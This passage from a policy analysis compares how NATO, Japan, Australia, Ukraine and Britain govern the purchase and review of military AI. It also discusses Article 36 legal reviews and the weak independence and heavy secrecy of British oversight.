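NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They overlap heavily with the British five, and the alliance leaves its members to apply them. A certification standard would be more useful, because a supplier could demonstrate compliance once and show the result to several buyers. NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on one in February 2023 and hoped to finish that year, but in November 2024 JSP 936 still described it as in development. Members would also have to agree on how much evidence is enough, which is harder than agreeing on principles.

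Japan's defence ministry issued a guideline in June 2025 for the research and development of AI-equipped defence systems. Staff first classify each system's risk by how far the AI influences the use of destructive force. High-risk systems then go through a legal and policy review, followed by a technical review of matters such as human responsibility, bias and reliability. A project to build a fully autonomous lethal weapon fails the first review. This rule gives officials a clear ground for refusal, which Britain has chosen not to give its own officials. However, much depends on the initial classification, because software that only advises an analyst could be classed as lower risk while still contributing to attacks.

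Australia's 2024 policy on responsible AI for government agencies exempts the defence portfolio, so the military sets its own rules. In 2021, Australian defence scientists published a practical method for responsible AI, with a checklist, a risk matrix and, for riskier projects, a plan in which the supplier explains how it will meet legal and ethical requirements. They presented it as research, not official policy. Australia's firmest obligation therefore comes from Article 36, and it has described its review process to other states in some detail.

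Ukraine prioritises speed in buying defence technology. Brave1, a government organisation that supports defence technology companies, runs an online market where military units can choose drones and other equipment directly and buy them with points earned for strikes confirmed on video. This quickly directs money to products that work at the front and gives soldiers more influence over purchases than most armies allow. But a points system based on confirmed strikes would not show how often a product had mistaken a civilian vehicle for a military one unless somebody also recorded those mistakes.

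Article 36 still binds Ukraine in wartime, but little has been published about how its officials review AI products for legal and ethical problems. A country under invasion has good reasons to shorten its procedures and keep them secret from the enemy. The reviews may well be taking place, but outsiders don't have enough information to judge their quality.

### Enforcement, independence and secrecy

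The strictest of these rules can be less specific than the others. Article 36 is binding law but contains no test. JSP 936 has dozens of compulsory steps, but it is MOD policy, which the MOD can tailor or rewrite. Stronger international rules don't appear to be close. When a member of parliament asked in October 2026 how Britain was working with others to regulate military AI, the government's answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed a UN resolution, follow-up discussions, an international process on responsible military AI and work with NATO, none of which is a treaty on military AI.

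Independence is even weaker, because under the 2022 and 2024 British documents the second permanent secretary helps to drive AI adoption, oversees the ethical framework, receives the annual assurance statements and approves the most serious risks. Someone responsible for both adoption and restraint can weigh them against each other, but will also face pressure to approve. The Defence Safety Authority, which sets safety rules and investigates accidents, is a more independent check, although it too is part of the MOD. Parliament is outside the department but can only examine what the MOD shows it. Its Defence Committee found in 2025 that AI expertise had limited influence on purchasing decisions.

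The MOD publishes more about its procedures than about their results. According to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, it has refused to give any details of three Royal Air Force programmes involving AI, called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. The campaign group opposes autonomous weapons, but its complaint has merit because people outside the MOD cannot tell whether those programmes had an ethical risk assessment, what rating they received or who approved them.

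Some of this secrecy protects soldiers. If the ministry announced that its software fails in snow, an enemy would move its vehicles in snow. But an enemy would learn very little from how many systems received each risk rating, how many had a legal review, and how many were sent back or refused. If a defence ministry disclosed that it had rejected three systems out of forty, an enemy could do almost nothing with that figure, but the public would learn that officials sometimes reject systems.
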